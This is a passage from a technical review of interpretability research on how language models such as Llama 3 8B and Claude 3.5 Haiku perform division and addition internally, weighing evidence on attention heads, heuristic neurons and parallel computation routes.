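1. For layers 0 to 14, they discard what the tokens have learned about each other's numbers. They replace the vector at "3" with its average over many divisions by 3 that have different dividends. At "=", they average over both numbers.
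2. In layers 15 and 16, "=" can read from all the earlier tokens. Every other token can read only itself and the start token.
3. From layer 17 on, "=" can also read only itself and the start token.

Mamidanna and colleagues developed this scheme on sums of three numbers. The reduced model did nearly as well as the full one as long as the averaging stopped by layer 14, but it collapsed when they extended the averaging to layer 15. Two layers of transfer were then enough. They applied the scheme to division without adjusting it, and it preserved 88.7 percent of the divisions that the full model gets right, compared with 77.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. They define faithfulness as this percentage, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.96 for the six-head circuit, which is based on logits.

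Their division problems used numbers up to 100 and had whole-number answers, so they are closer to 24 ÷ 3 than prompts that drop the remainder. But many were very easy. Only 582 pairs of numbers meet these conditions, and in about half of them the dividend is 0, the divisor is 1 or the two numbers are equal. A model can answer those without knowing any times table, and the overall score doesn't show accuracy on the harder problems.

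A second experiment used the full model but, in one layer at a time, stopped "=" from reading any other token except the start token. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Mamidanna and colleagues then removed the heads in these two layers one by one, starting with the least important. On three-number addition, the reduced model kept 95.5 percent accuracy with 59 of the 64 heads removed. L15H13 and L16H21 were among the few heads left, and they read from the second and first numbers respectively, as in the two-number circuit. This search covered only addition and subtraction.

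The timing result doesn't apply to the operator. Mamidanna and colleagues averaged over prompts with different numbers but the same operation, so every averaged vector still encoded that the problem was a division. Information about the operator can therefore reach "=" much earlier, and L2H2 suggests that this happens in layer 2. That would let a head in layer 15 compute a query at "=" that depends on the operation.

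Some of the 11 percent of divisions that the reduced model loses may depend on heads outside the two-layer window. L18H16 is in the six-head division circuit, but the reduced model prevents it from reading the operands. The window is also less distinct in older models. In GPT-J, Mamidanna and colleagues had to start the transfer at layer 9 and let it run for eight layers, but the reduced model still kept only 44 percent of the correct divisions. The wording of the prompt matters too. The reduced Llama 3 8B handled "The sum of 3 and 5 is" well but solved almost none of the addition and subtraction problems about people with cookies, so the full model may well solve a story about sharing 24 cookies among 3 children in a different way.

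Researchers applied the logit lens to every head in Llama 3 8B. Only two heads, one in layer 26 and one in layer 28, consistently ranked the correct answer among their top three tokens. The answer had already appeared in the output of earlier feed-forward layers, and both heads attended mostly to the start token, which contains nothing about the problem. They therefore seem more likely to repeat or adjust an existing answer than to retrieve one. The logit lens can miss an answer in an unfamiliar format, so these findings don't prove that the heads in layers 15 and 16 carry only operands, but they give no sign that those heads carry the answer.

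### The case for stored facts

Yu and Ananiadou argue for the storing view from experiments on Llama-7B. Removing head 19 in layer 14 cut accuracy on two-digit division from 51.4 to 13.8 percent, averaged over four phrasings of the problem, some with numbers written as words. With a single phrasing, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 35.6 percent on one-digit division, from 48.6 to 13.7 percent on two-digit, and from 19.0 to 9.7 percent on three-digit. They count 72 ÷ 8 as one-digit division, so 24 ÷ 3 also counts as one-digit.

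The model lost about 55, 72 and 49 percent of its correct answers. Yu and Ananiadou regard these losses as similar and infer from this that the head stores one-digit facts.

They also considered whether the head only handles adjustments between digits, such as carrying a 1 in addition. In 15 + 32, each digit of the answer follows from a one-digit sum, but in 15 + 37 the tens digit needs the extra 1. For division, they counted the last digit of an answer as a memory case and the earlier digits as adjustment cases. Zeroing the most important division head reduced accuracy by 63.6 percent on the memory cases and by 75.2 percent on the adjustment cases (both relative decreases). Because accuracy also fell sharply on the memory cases, they rejected the idea that the head only makes adjustments.

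They then place the head in a sequence of four stages, which they worked out mainly on the example 3 + 5 = 8:

1. Neurons in the early feed-forward layers strengthen features of the input numbers.
2. Attention layers transform these features and move them to the last position.
3. An "arithmetic head" uses them to activate neurons in later feed-forward layers that favour the answer.
4. Among these later neurons, those in lower layers activate those in higher layers, and together they raise the answer's probability.

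For addition and subtraction, the arithmetic head is head 22 in layer 17. One of the neurons it activates has an output vector that favours "8", "eight" and "VIII". When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the head on 3 + 5, this neuron's activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95. They found the same sequence for division with head 19 in layer 14, although the evidence for the fourth stage is weak. Zeroing the lowest of the 99 most important neurons weakened the important neurons' activations by 15.8 percent in addition and subtraction, but by only 1.3 percent in division.

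This sequence narrows the disagreement considerably, because in it attention layers already move the numbers and feed-forward neurons raise the score of the answer. When Yu and Ananiadou applied the attention weights of layer 15 to the model's vector for "3", the result was closest to words such as "three", "triple" and "triangle", which describe the operand rather than any answer. The arithmetic head would store the link between the numbers that arrive and the neurons that raise the score of the right answer.

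### Would losing a carrier look any different?

Similar damage at every length doesn't show whether a head stores division facts or carries the divisor, since losing either kind of head would affect problems of every length. Comparing memory cases with adjustment cases doesn't settle this either, because both need the operands, though the comparison does count against a head that only makes adjustments.

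The storing view gets better support from how selective these heads are. Yu and Ananiadou also zeroed heads in GPT-J, where a different head turned out to matter most for division. The figures are accuracies in percent on two-digit problems:

| Operation | Llama-7B, intact | Without head 19 of layer 14 | GPT-J, intact | Without head 14 of layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8 | 92.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
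| Subtraction | 94.4 | 93.2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Multiplication | 56.6 | 51.3 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Division | 51.4 | 13.8 | 51.5 | 34.4 |

Removing a head that carries the second operand in every operation, as L15H13 does in Llama 3 8B, should impair addition as well as division. Removing these two heads hardly affects addition. However, a head that only carries the divisor, and stores no quotients, could also be specific to division. If information about the operator reaches "=" before the head acts, it can shape the head's query so that the head attends to the divisor only in division problems. Or the head may deliver the divisor in a format that only the division neurons use. In either case, removing the head would mainly impair division.

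Zeroing a head also removes more than its information about the current problem. A head adds some constant output to the stream on almost every prompt, and later layers adapt to it during training. Without it, they receive vectors unlike any in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues show how much the method can matter. Their averaging method kept the early layers from using information about the other numbers, and the model kept almost all of its accuracy on three-number sums. When they did this in four other ways, including one that stopped tokens from attending to each other, the model couldn't solve a single problem. With any of those four methods, they would have concluded that the model needs to exchange information between the numbers in its early layers.

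A general disturbance is probably only part of the explanation for head 19, since it should have hurt addition more than it did. It could still exaggerate the damage to division if the head is active mainly during division. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that zeroing, adding noise and replacing outputs may give different results.

Their own follow-up on the later neurons is less convincing for division than for addition and subtraction. For each one-digit problem, they picked out the 99 feed-forward neurons whose contribution to the answer fell most when they zeroed the arithmetic head. Then they ran two tests. In one they silenced these 99 neurons, and in the other they silenced all the *other* neurons in the later feed-forward layers. The table gives the relative decrease in accuracy:

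| Neurons silenced | Addition and subtraction | Division |
|---|---|---|
| The 99 most important | 100% | 84.6% |
| All the others in the later layers | 3.9% | 48.7% |

These figures can't be percentage points, because Llama-7B gets only about 79 percent of one-digit divisions right to begin with. In addition and subtraction, the chosen neurons are necessary and nearly sufficient. In division, they are necessary for most of the correct answers, but on their own they preserve only about half. So even if head 19 activates the right neurons, much of the division depends on neurons outside this chain, and other heads may well provide their input. It is therefore hard to describe head 19 as the place where Llama-7B stores its division facts.

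Patching the head's output from one division into another would be a better test than removing it, because whichever answer becomes more likely would indicate whether the head passes on the dividend, the divisor or the quotient.

The nearest existing result for Llama-7B is Stolfo and colleagues' same-answer test, which they ran with single-digit answers. The upper feed-forward layers' share of the effect fell from 36.1 to 7.5 percent when the answers matched, much as it had in GPT-J. GPT-J's division head, in layer 14, is also within the range of layers where they found that attention carries operands. Neither result isolates the head itself, but both make it more likely that these heads deliver parts of the problem than its answer.

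## How feed-forward neurons produce the answer

An attention head that adds a contribution from each number can't single out the pair 24 and 3. Feed-forward neurons don't have this limit because their response isn't proportional to their input.

A hypothetical neuron could receive 1 unit of input if the dividend is in the twenties, 1 unit if the divisor is 3, and a constant −1.5. It outputs zero whenever the total is negative. The total is 0.5 for 24 ÷ 3, so the neuron is active. The total is −0.5 for 24 ÷ 4 and 32 ÷ 3, and −1.5 for 32 ÷ 4, so the neuron stays off. It responds only to the combination of a dividend in the twenties and a divisor of 3, and its output vector can raise the scores of answers that suit that combination.

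### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading such a layer that most later work on arithmetic has adopted. Leaving out constant terms, they write the layer's output as

FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₘ) vₘ

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and each of the m neurons has a key k (its input pattern) and a value v (its output vector). The function f sets negative numbers to zero or is a smoother function with a similar effect. If "24 / 3 =" gives neuron 1 an activation of 2, neuron 2 an activation of 0.5 and the rest zero, the layer adds 2v₁ + 0.5v₂ to the stream. These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike those of attention heads, which change with the prompt. In this terminology every neuron is a "memory", including one that responds to all even numbers.

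Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a small 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 keys, they collected the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

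The values were harder to interpret. In layers 1 to 10, a value's top token almost never matched the word that followed the text that most strongly activated its key. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is low but far above the chance level of 0.0004 percent.

Single neurons also usually did not determine a layer's top-ranked token. Between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active at once, and in at least 68 percent of examples the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every neuron in it. The exceptions often involved very common words or prompts of fewer than five tokens, and Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns. The prompt "24 / 3 =" has four tokens, so it could be such an exception.

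Llama 3 uses a more complicated layer, in which each neuron has two input patterns and multiplies its responses to them. Nikankin and colleagues treat the product as the neuron's activation and otherwise keep the key-value view. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) checked how well this works in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the neurons with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of simpler features. Classifiers for properties such as sentiment scored 0.876 with the neurons of a middle layer and 0.879 with the autoencoder. But a model with random weights scored 0.837 on the same test, so this measure alone is weak support for the key-value view. The ten most active neurons accounted for only 24 percent of the variance in the layer's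 output, which again suggests that the output is usually a sum of many contributions.

### When the answer becomes readable

In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer accurately only at "=" and only from layer 16 of 32. This fits the finding by Mamidanna and colleagues that the numbers reach "=" in layers 15 and 16. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers from that point on write the answer, since these make up nearly all of the circuit there. (The six-head division circuit still has one head in layer 16 and one in layer 18.)

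More recently, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained similar probes on the same model and found that the answer became readable at a slightly later layer. The probes' accuracy first exceeded 50 percent at layer 19 and peaked at 92 percent at layer 29. Their 9,399 prompts had 990 different answers, whereas many of the earlier study's divisions had the answer 0. Repeated answers are easier for a probe to learn, which may explain part of the difference.

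With the logit lens, the answer appears later still, though in a different model. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the lens to additions and subtractions in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022 with 44 layers. In additions with numbers and results below 100, the right answer appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. With larger numbers, it appeared around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply only in the last layer. By layer 28, the numbers that the lens ranked highest after attention were already roughly the right size. The model may therefore work out the approximate size of the answer before its exact value, and it may solve small problems in earlier layers. Baeumel and colleagues didn't test whether this also holds for division.

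Their results also show that the lens is a poor guide to when information reaches a position. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the attention output of layer 14 between an addition and a subtraction, the probability of the right answer fell by more than 30 percent. Information about the operator was therefore already reaching "=" at layer 14, although the plus sign did not dominate the lens reading until after attention in layer 37.

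### Two hundred neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. They kept the 200 highest-ranked neurons in each layer from 16 on and replaced the others' activations with their averages. The circuit remained highly faithful with these neurons, roughly 1.5 percent of each layer. Across the 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons for each operation.

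The sets of important neurons for any two operations overlap by 54 percent on average, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the size of the two sets combined. If two sets of 3,200 share s neurons, the combined set has 6,400 − s, and s / (6,400 − s) = 0.54 gives s ≈ 2,240. Two operations therefore share about 70 percent of their important neurons, and a typical set for another operation lacks only about 30 percent of the division neurons. Nikankin and colleagues infer from the 54 percent figure that roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, but this calculation doesn't support that inference.

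This much sharing makes sense if the neurons respond to general properties. A neuron that detects an even first number could be useful in all four operations, whereas one that stores the quotient of 24 and 3 wouldn't help with addition. However, a shared neuron could respond to a different property in each operation.

### Five types of rule

Nikankin and colleagues looked at how each neuron's activation varied with the two numbers and found five types of pattern:

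| Type | When the neuron is active | Example in division |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the answer lies within an interval | Neuron 3168 of layer 30: quotient from 4 to 6 |
| Modulo | An operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a fixed number | Even dividend (made up) |
| Pattern | The digits of an operand or the answer fit a template | Neuron 10704 of layer 17: dividend ends in 0 |
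| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | 24 ÷ 24, where the answer is 1 (made up) |
| Multi-result | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Neuron 9306 of layer 24: quotient is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The multi-result type is defined only for division. The neuron in the last row is the published example most relevant to 24 ÷ 3, because its output vector favours the token "8" over every other number. But it would also favour "8" over "7" for 21 ÷ 3, so it can't produce the right answer on its own.

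The modulo type covers more than odd and even numbers. One multiplication neuron responds to multiples of 13, and the ten numbers its output vector boosts most, including 585, 936 and 364, are all multiples of 13. The circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to number vectors don't distinguish multiples of 13 from other numbers, so the model must represent them in another way.

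Some neurons raise the scores of answers directly, and Nikankin and colleagues call their rules direct heuristics. Others implement indirect heuristics, which respond to one operand and write features that later layers can use. The neuron that detects dividends ending in 0 appears to be indirect, because the numbers whose scores it raises most (568, 316, 773 and so on) have no obvious connection with that pattern.

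To label a neuron, the researchers went through these steps:

1. They recorded its activation at "=" for every pair of numbers in the operation.
2. For direct rules, they multiplied each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives the right answer.
3. If a rule covered k problems, they took the k problems with the highest values.
4. If the rule covered at least 60 percent of these, they assigned it to the neuron.

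By this procedure, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation fit at least one type. Some rules are very easy to fit, which makes this result less impressive. Half of all problems have an even dividend, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would already reach about 50 percent on that rule. One division neuron is labelled "quotient from 0 to 100", which covers almost every division in the data. For the multi-result type, the researchers chose the set of answers by looking at which ones the neuron favoured, so the rule was partly fitted to the neuron.

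Some of these neurons may also belong to the digit-by-digit circuits that *Modular Arithmetic* proposes for Llama 3 8B. The paper examined the 20 neurons per layer that best distinguished the values of each digit, in layers 15 to 24, and found that many followed patterns like those in the table. *Modular Arithmetic* calls this result preliminary but suggests that heuristic neurons could be components of the digit circuits rather than an alternative to them.

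### How the rules could add up to 8

A model can apply a rule about the quotient without dividing first, by comparing the dividend with multiples of the divisor. The quotient is at least 7 if the dividend is at least 7 times the divisor, and below 10 if the dividend is less than 10 times the divisor. Since 24 is at least 21 and less than 30, the quotient of 24 and 3 is from 7 to 9.

A neuron could make such a comparison with a weighted sum, adding the dividend's size to −7 times the divisor's. Tighter comparisons would even identify the answer, 8, since 24 is at least 8 × 3 but less than 9 × 3. But they would need to distinguish 24 from 23 reliably, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the straight-line measure of size in GPT-J was too imprecise for exact addition. Rules about remainders and final digits could supply the missing precision.

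The following table shows how this might work for 24 ÷ 3. All the numbers in it are invented, and each entry is the amount that a rule adds to an answer's logit:

| Rule | Type | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient from 7 to 9 | Range | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dividend from 20 to 29 and divisor from 2 to 4 | Range | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even dividend and odd divisor | Modulo | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
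| Dividend ends in 4 and divisor ends in 3 | Pattern | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Quotient is 1, 2, 7 or 8 | Multi-result | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Dividend is a multiple of 3 | Modulo | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Equal operands (not active) | Identical operands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.9** | **2.2** | **3.9** | **2.1** |

If these four answers start out equal and we ignore all others, 8 gets a probability of about 67 percent, compared with 12 percent for 7. One of the rules works against 8 by raising 6 and 9, but the others outweigh it.

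The final-digit rule gives 8 its largest lead, because a whole number times 3 ends in 4 only if that number ends in 8. Without this rule, the score for 8 falls to 3.0 but is still the highest. Removing the even-odd rule as well lowers it to 2.2, level with 7. Both rules hold only for exact divisions. If the model has to drop the remainder, 22 ÷ 3 gives 7, which is odd, and 34 ÷ 3 gives 11, which does not end in 8.

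### Removing the rules

If a model works like this, switching off all the neurons of one rule should moderately reduce accuracy, mainly on problems that fit the rule. Nikankin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B. For each rule, they selected 100 problems that fit it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly, and then set the rule's neurons to zero. Accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, while accuracy on the others fell less.

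The comparison controls well for the general disturbance that zeroing neurons can cause, because the same neurons are zeroed in both groups of problems. Nikankin and colleagues say most of the answers stayed the same because several other rules support each answer and because the neurons don't always respond to problems that fit their rule.

In a second experiment, they started from the problem rather than the rule. For each problem the model answered correctly, they listed the rules that applied, given its operands and answer, and removed the neurons that best fit those rules. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. The same happened in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

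The second experiment is strong evidence that these neurons help produce the answer, but weaker evidence that they follow the proposed rules. Because the selection depends on the correct answer, it favours neurons whose output vectors promote that answer. Removing neurons that promote 8 would make 8 less likely under almost any theory of how the model divides. The experiment by rule is more informative because it compares problems that fit a pattern with problems that don't.

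### Wrong answers and earlier stages of training

Nikankin and colleagues attribute the model's wrong answers to rules that give the correct answer too little support, rather than to missing rules. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly with 50 that it had got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower.

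The difference was small, and this measure covers only the neurons' support for the correct answer. In the invented example, the model prints 8 because 8 has a total score of 3.9 and 7 has only 2.2. If some rule added 2 to the score of 7, the model would print 7 even though the support for 8 hadn't changed. To explain an error, one would also need to know how much the same neurons contributed to the wrong answer the model gave.

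Nikankin and colleagues also examined whether a model first learns arithmetic in some other way and develops these rules later. They studied copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved and published throughout training, from step 23,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The finished model's neurons had taken on their rules gradually. At each intermediate stage, the rules already in place accounted for an average of 79 percent of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

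They found no sign of an older mechanism that the rules had replaced, although one could have existed before step 23,000. Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic. The finished model gets 30 percent of additions, 27 percent of multiplications and 4 percent of subtractions right. It does well only in division, with 75 percent, and that figure is misleading.

### What the division scores measure

Nikankin and colleagues point out that half of their divisions, which drop the remainder, have the answer 0, and that this inflates the scores of the smaller models. The table compares the four models' accuracy with that of three simple strategies:

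| Model or strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.73 |
| GPT-J | 0.64 |
| Always answer 0 | 0.50 |
| Answer 0 if the dividend is smaller than the divisor, otherwise 1 | 0.75 |
| Get every quotient up to 5 right and every larger one wrong | 0.92 |

The accuracies of the strategies follow from counting the problems. With operands from 0 to 300, there are 301 possible dividends and 300 possible divisors (leaving out 0), which makes 90,300 pairs. The quotient is 0 when the dividend is smaller than the divisor. For a divisor b, this is true of the b dividends from 0 to b − 1, so the number of such pairs is

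1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150

This is exactly half of the total. For larger quotients, imagine all the pairs as points in a square. The quotient is at least q wherever the dividend is at least q times the divisor, and these points form a triangle that covers about 1/(2q) of the square. Subtracting the triangle for q + 1 leaves the share of problems whose quotient is exactly q:

share(q) ≈ 1/(2q) − 1/(2(q + 1)) = 1/(2q(q + 1))

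The formula gives a quarter for a quotient of 1 and 1/144, or 0.7 percent, for a quotient of 8. An exact count gives these figures:

| Quotient | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,150 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 22,650 | 25.1% |
| 2 | 7,550 | 8.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 7,550 | 8.4% |
| 6 or 7 | 1,887 | 2.1% |
| 8 | 629 | 0.7% |
| 9 or more | 4,884 | 5.4% |

Problems without a remainder are also rare. There are 2,067 of them, or 2.3 percent, and 300 of these have a dividend of 0. Only 37 have the answer 8, from 8 ÷ 1 to 296 ÷ 37.

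These accuracies are therefore almost no evidence of how well a model handles 24 ÷ 3. A model could match Llama 3 8B's score without ever getting a quotient of 8 right, and it could fail every exact division and still score nearly 0.98. Pythia-6.9B does no better than a strategy that only compares the two numbers, and GPT-J does worse. Llama 3 70B also scores below that strategy, although it gets at least 97 percent right in each of the other operations. It seems unlikely that this model is so bad at dividing. Its score may be low because the prompt doesn't indicate that it should drop the remainder.

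The same imbalance probably affects the search for division neurons, which used 100 correctly answered problems. If the researchers drew these evenly from all the pairs, about three-quarters would have the answer 0 or 1, and on average fewer than one would have the answer 8. Neurons that rank highly on such a sample may mostly help the model compare the sizes of two numbers. The evidence that Llama 3 8B uses a bag of heuristics is therefore much stronger for arithmetic in general than for exact divisions such as 24 ÷ 3.

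### The same neurons in word problems and code

Naganna and colleagues reduced this imbalance by choosing problems with as many different answers as possible. They wanted to know whether Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models use the same neurons when a problem appears in symbols, in a short story or in Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onward by their effect on the answer, then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three.

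In Llama 3 8B, the researchers found 768 shared neurons for division and similar numbers for the other operations. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced the circuit's faithfulness, while removing equally many random ones had little effect. They also did the reverse, averaging out all the other neurons in these layers. For addition and subtraction, the neurons shared among the top 100 to 500 per layer were enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model. For multiplication and division, faithfulness recovered more gradually as the researchers included more neurons. These tests left attention and the first 16 layers intact, so they concern only the last part of the calculation.

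The researchers then looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. For division, copying from word problems to symbols corrected about 90 percent. Copying from code to symbols gave more variable results, which got worse when the researchers included more neurons.

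Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from differences in how strongly its neurons are active. But in the successful run, neurons in the later layers are writing the correct answer to the stream, so copying their activations may simply copy the answer. High recovery rates therefore show that the formats use compatible neurons to *write* an answer, but not that they calculate it in the same way.

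The match is also weakest for division. Of the 768 shared division neurons, only 424, or 55 percent, received any rule label, compared with 76 percent for addition and all of them for multiplication. The rule families that Naganna and colleagues describe don't include sets of unrelated answers, which may explain part of the gap. They also advise caution about all the division results, because the division problems written in symbols had only about 96 different answers.

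Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced model fails on stories about cookies, but that does not rule out shared neurons. A language model may need to do more work to find the two numbers and recognise the operation in a story. Once that information reaches the last token, though, many of the same neurons could raise the answer's score.

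## Which parts of the work run in parallel

According to the account, several attention heads work on 24 ÷ 3 in parallel. In a transformer, "parallel" can refer to token positions, attention heads, neurons or whole routes through the layers. The first three are built into the design, so only the claim about routes needs experiments to support it.

When a model reads "24 / 3 =", each layer updates the vectors at all four token positions at the same time. This makes reading fast but contributes little to the division. The experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 8B does nearly all of the calculation at "=", so the earlier positions mostly prepare features of 24 and 3. The model can't generate tokens in parallel this way, because each one needs a new forward pass that starts after the previous token is complete.

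Within a layer, all the attention heads read the same incoming stream, and the layer adds up their outputs. The same is true of the neurons in a feed-forward layer. Nikankin and colleagues kept 3,200 division neurons in Llama 3 8B, 200 in each of 16 layers. The 200 neurons in a layer operate in parallel, and the layers run one after another.

A model may also have separate routes, each a chain of components that works out a different property of the answer, such as its size or last digit. The model's design doesn't guarantee that it will have these routes.

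The layers run in order, so only heads in the same layer act at the same time. In the six-head division circuit, two heads share layer 15, so neither can use the other's output. The head in layer 18 can use the output of both. The two numbers also arrive one after the other, the divisor in layer 15 and the dividend in layer 16. The two heads in layer 15 are the only ones that share a layer, so this circuit is a rather poor example of several heads working at once.

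Two routes can be independent even when their components are in different layers. For example, the head that brings in the dividend might act after the divisor's head, yet do exactly the same thing whatever that head has added to the residual stream. To test for independence, researchers disturb one route and check whether the other continues as before.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known example of separate routes comes from addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=" with 95.

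Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers. It has 30 million artificial neurons, called features, and only a small share of them are active at any time. For each prompt, the researchers computed an attribution graph. Its nodes are active features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature raises or lowers later features and the scores of possible answers. They removed the weakest nodes and arrows and grouped similar features by hand. To find out what a feature does in arithmetic, they recorded its activity at "=" for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99.

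The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main routes:

- **Size.** A feature for adding a number near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates one for adding such a number. This leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

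The two numbers ending in 5 nearest to 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The size estimate can therefore be off by a few without changing the answer. Neither route carries a 1 from the units to the tens, although Claude, when asked, says that it carries the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature, because it works like an entry in the addition table that children learn. The model has memorised this entry rather than the answer to 36 + 59, and it uses the same entry for 16 + 29 and 86 + 9.

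Each route still consists of steps in order, and for an ordinary neuron there is a mathematical reason. Its input is a sum of one contribution from each number, so it faces much the same limit as a single attention head. If it is active for both 24 ÷ 3 and 32 ÷ 4, it must also be active for 24 ÷ 4 or 32 ÷ 3, neither of which has the answer 8. To detect every quotient of 8, the model first needs neurons for narrower combinations, and a later layer can then gather their results. (A neuron in Llama 3 can escape this limit because it multiplies two responses.)

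Claude 3.5 Haiku can also use one calculation as a step in another. When it completes (4 + 5) * 3 with 27, the features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to output 9, but they also feed the features that multiply 9 by 3.

### What the interventions show

Because an attribution graph describes the substitute model, the researchers had to check its routes in the original model. For 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for the ending 6. This weakened the entire last-digit route but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the size route without affecting the last-digit route. This is good evidence that the two routes are largely independent.

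The exact digits are harder to explain. The answer 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the ending 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup-table feature active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, which is 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected if that feature belongs to a separate route.

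The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the ones that worked. They describe these examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context but not how common it is. They also note that the substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. Anthropic says in its summary that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

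A more important limit for the claim about attention heads is that the substitute replaces only the feed-forward layers and copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. So although the results are evidence for parallel routes, they don't identify the heads that supply these routes or show whether those heads work at the same time.

Parallel routes can lead to the same answer instead of dividing up the work. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gets to Austin through Texas, but it also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Similarly, a model could both recall a memorised answer to 24 ÷ 3 and calculate it. If either route were enough on its own, the model would still print 8 after researchers switched off the other.

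### How separate the routes are in other models

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split between size and remainders in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers. After extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, the model answered 99.74 percent of new problems correctly. Its feed-forward layers mainly raised the scores of numbers close to the right answer, while its attention layers mainly raised the scores of numbers with the right remainder, such as all even numbers when the answer is even.

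To test this, they used the same kind of waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in number vectors. Removing the slow waves, which encode approximate size, from the attention outputs did not harm the model's performance. Removing the fast waves, which encode remainders, from the feed-forward outputs did not harm it either.

The two parts of the work also seem less simultaneous than the graph for Claude might suggest. Between layers 20 and 30, the logit lens showed few correct answers, but many predictions were within 10 of the correct one. The model first approximates the sum and then refines it.

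Attention does not handle the last digit in every model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lookup-table features stand in for feed-forward neurons. Baeumel and colleagues found the more usual arrangement, in which attention passes information on and feed-forward layers combine it, but only in models that are good at arithmetic.

*Modular Arithmetic* tested whether a model uses separate groups of neurons for each digit of a sum. Llama 3 8B prints 578 as a single token, so it can't work out the three digits one at a time as it writes. The researchers ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the units-digit neurons with their activations from a run on 261 + 512 = 773. The model then printed 573.

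Swaps like this one produced the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the units digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent.

The probabilities also suggest that the separation is partial. When the researchers swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points on average. The intended answer gained 31 points, and answers whose tens digit also changed gained 11. About 30 points went to answers that were not a mixture of the two results. The problems involved no carrying, so each digit of the sum was independent of the others.

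### Could a last-digit route divide?

The following argument is arithmetic. Nobody has observed a language model dividing in this way.

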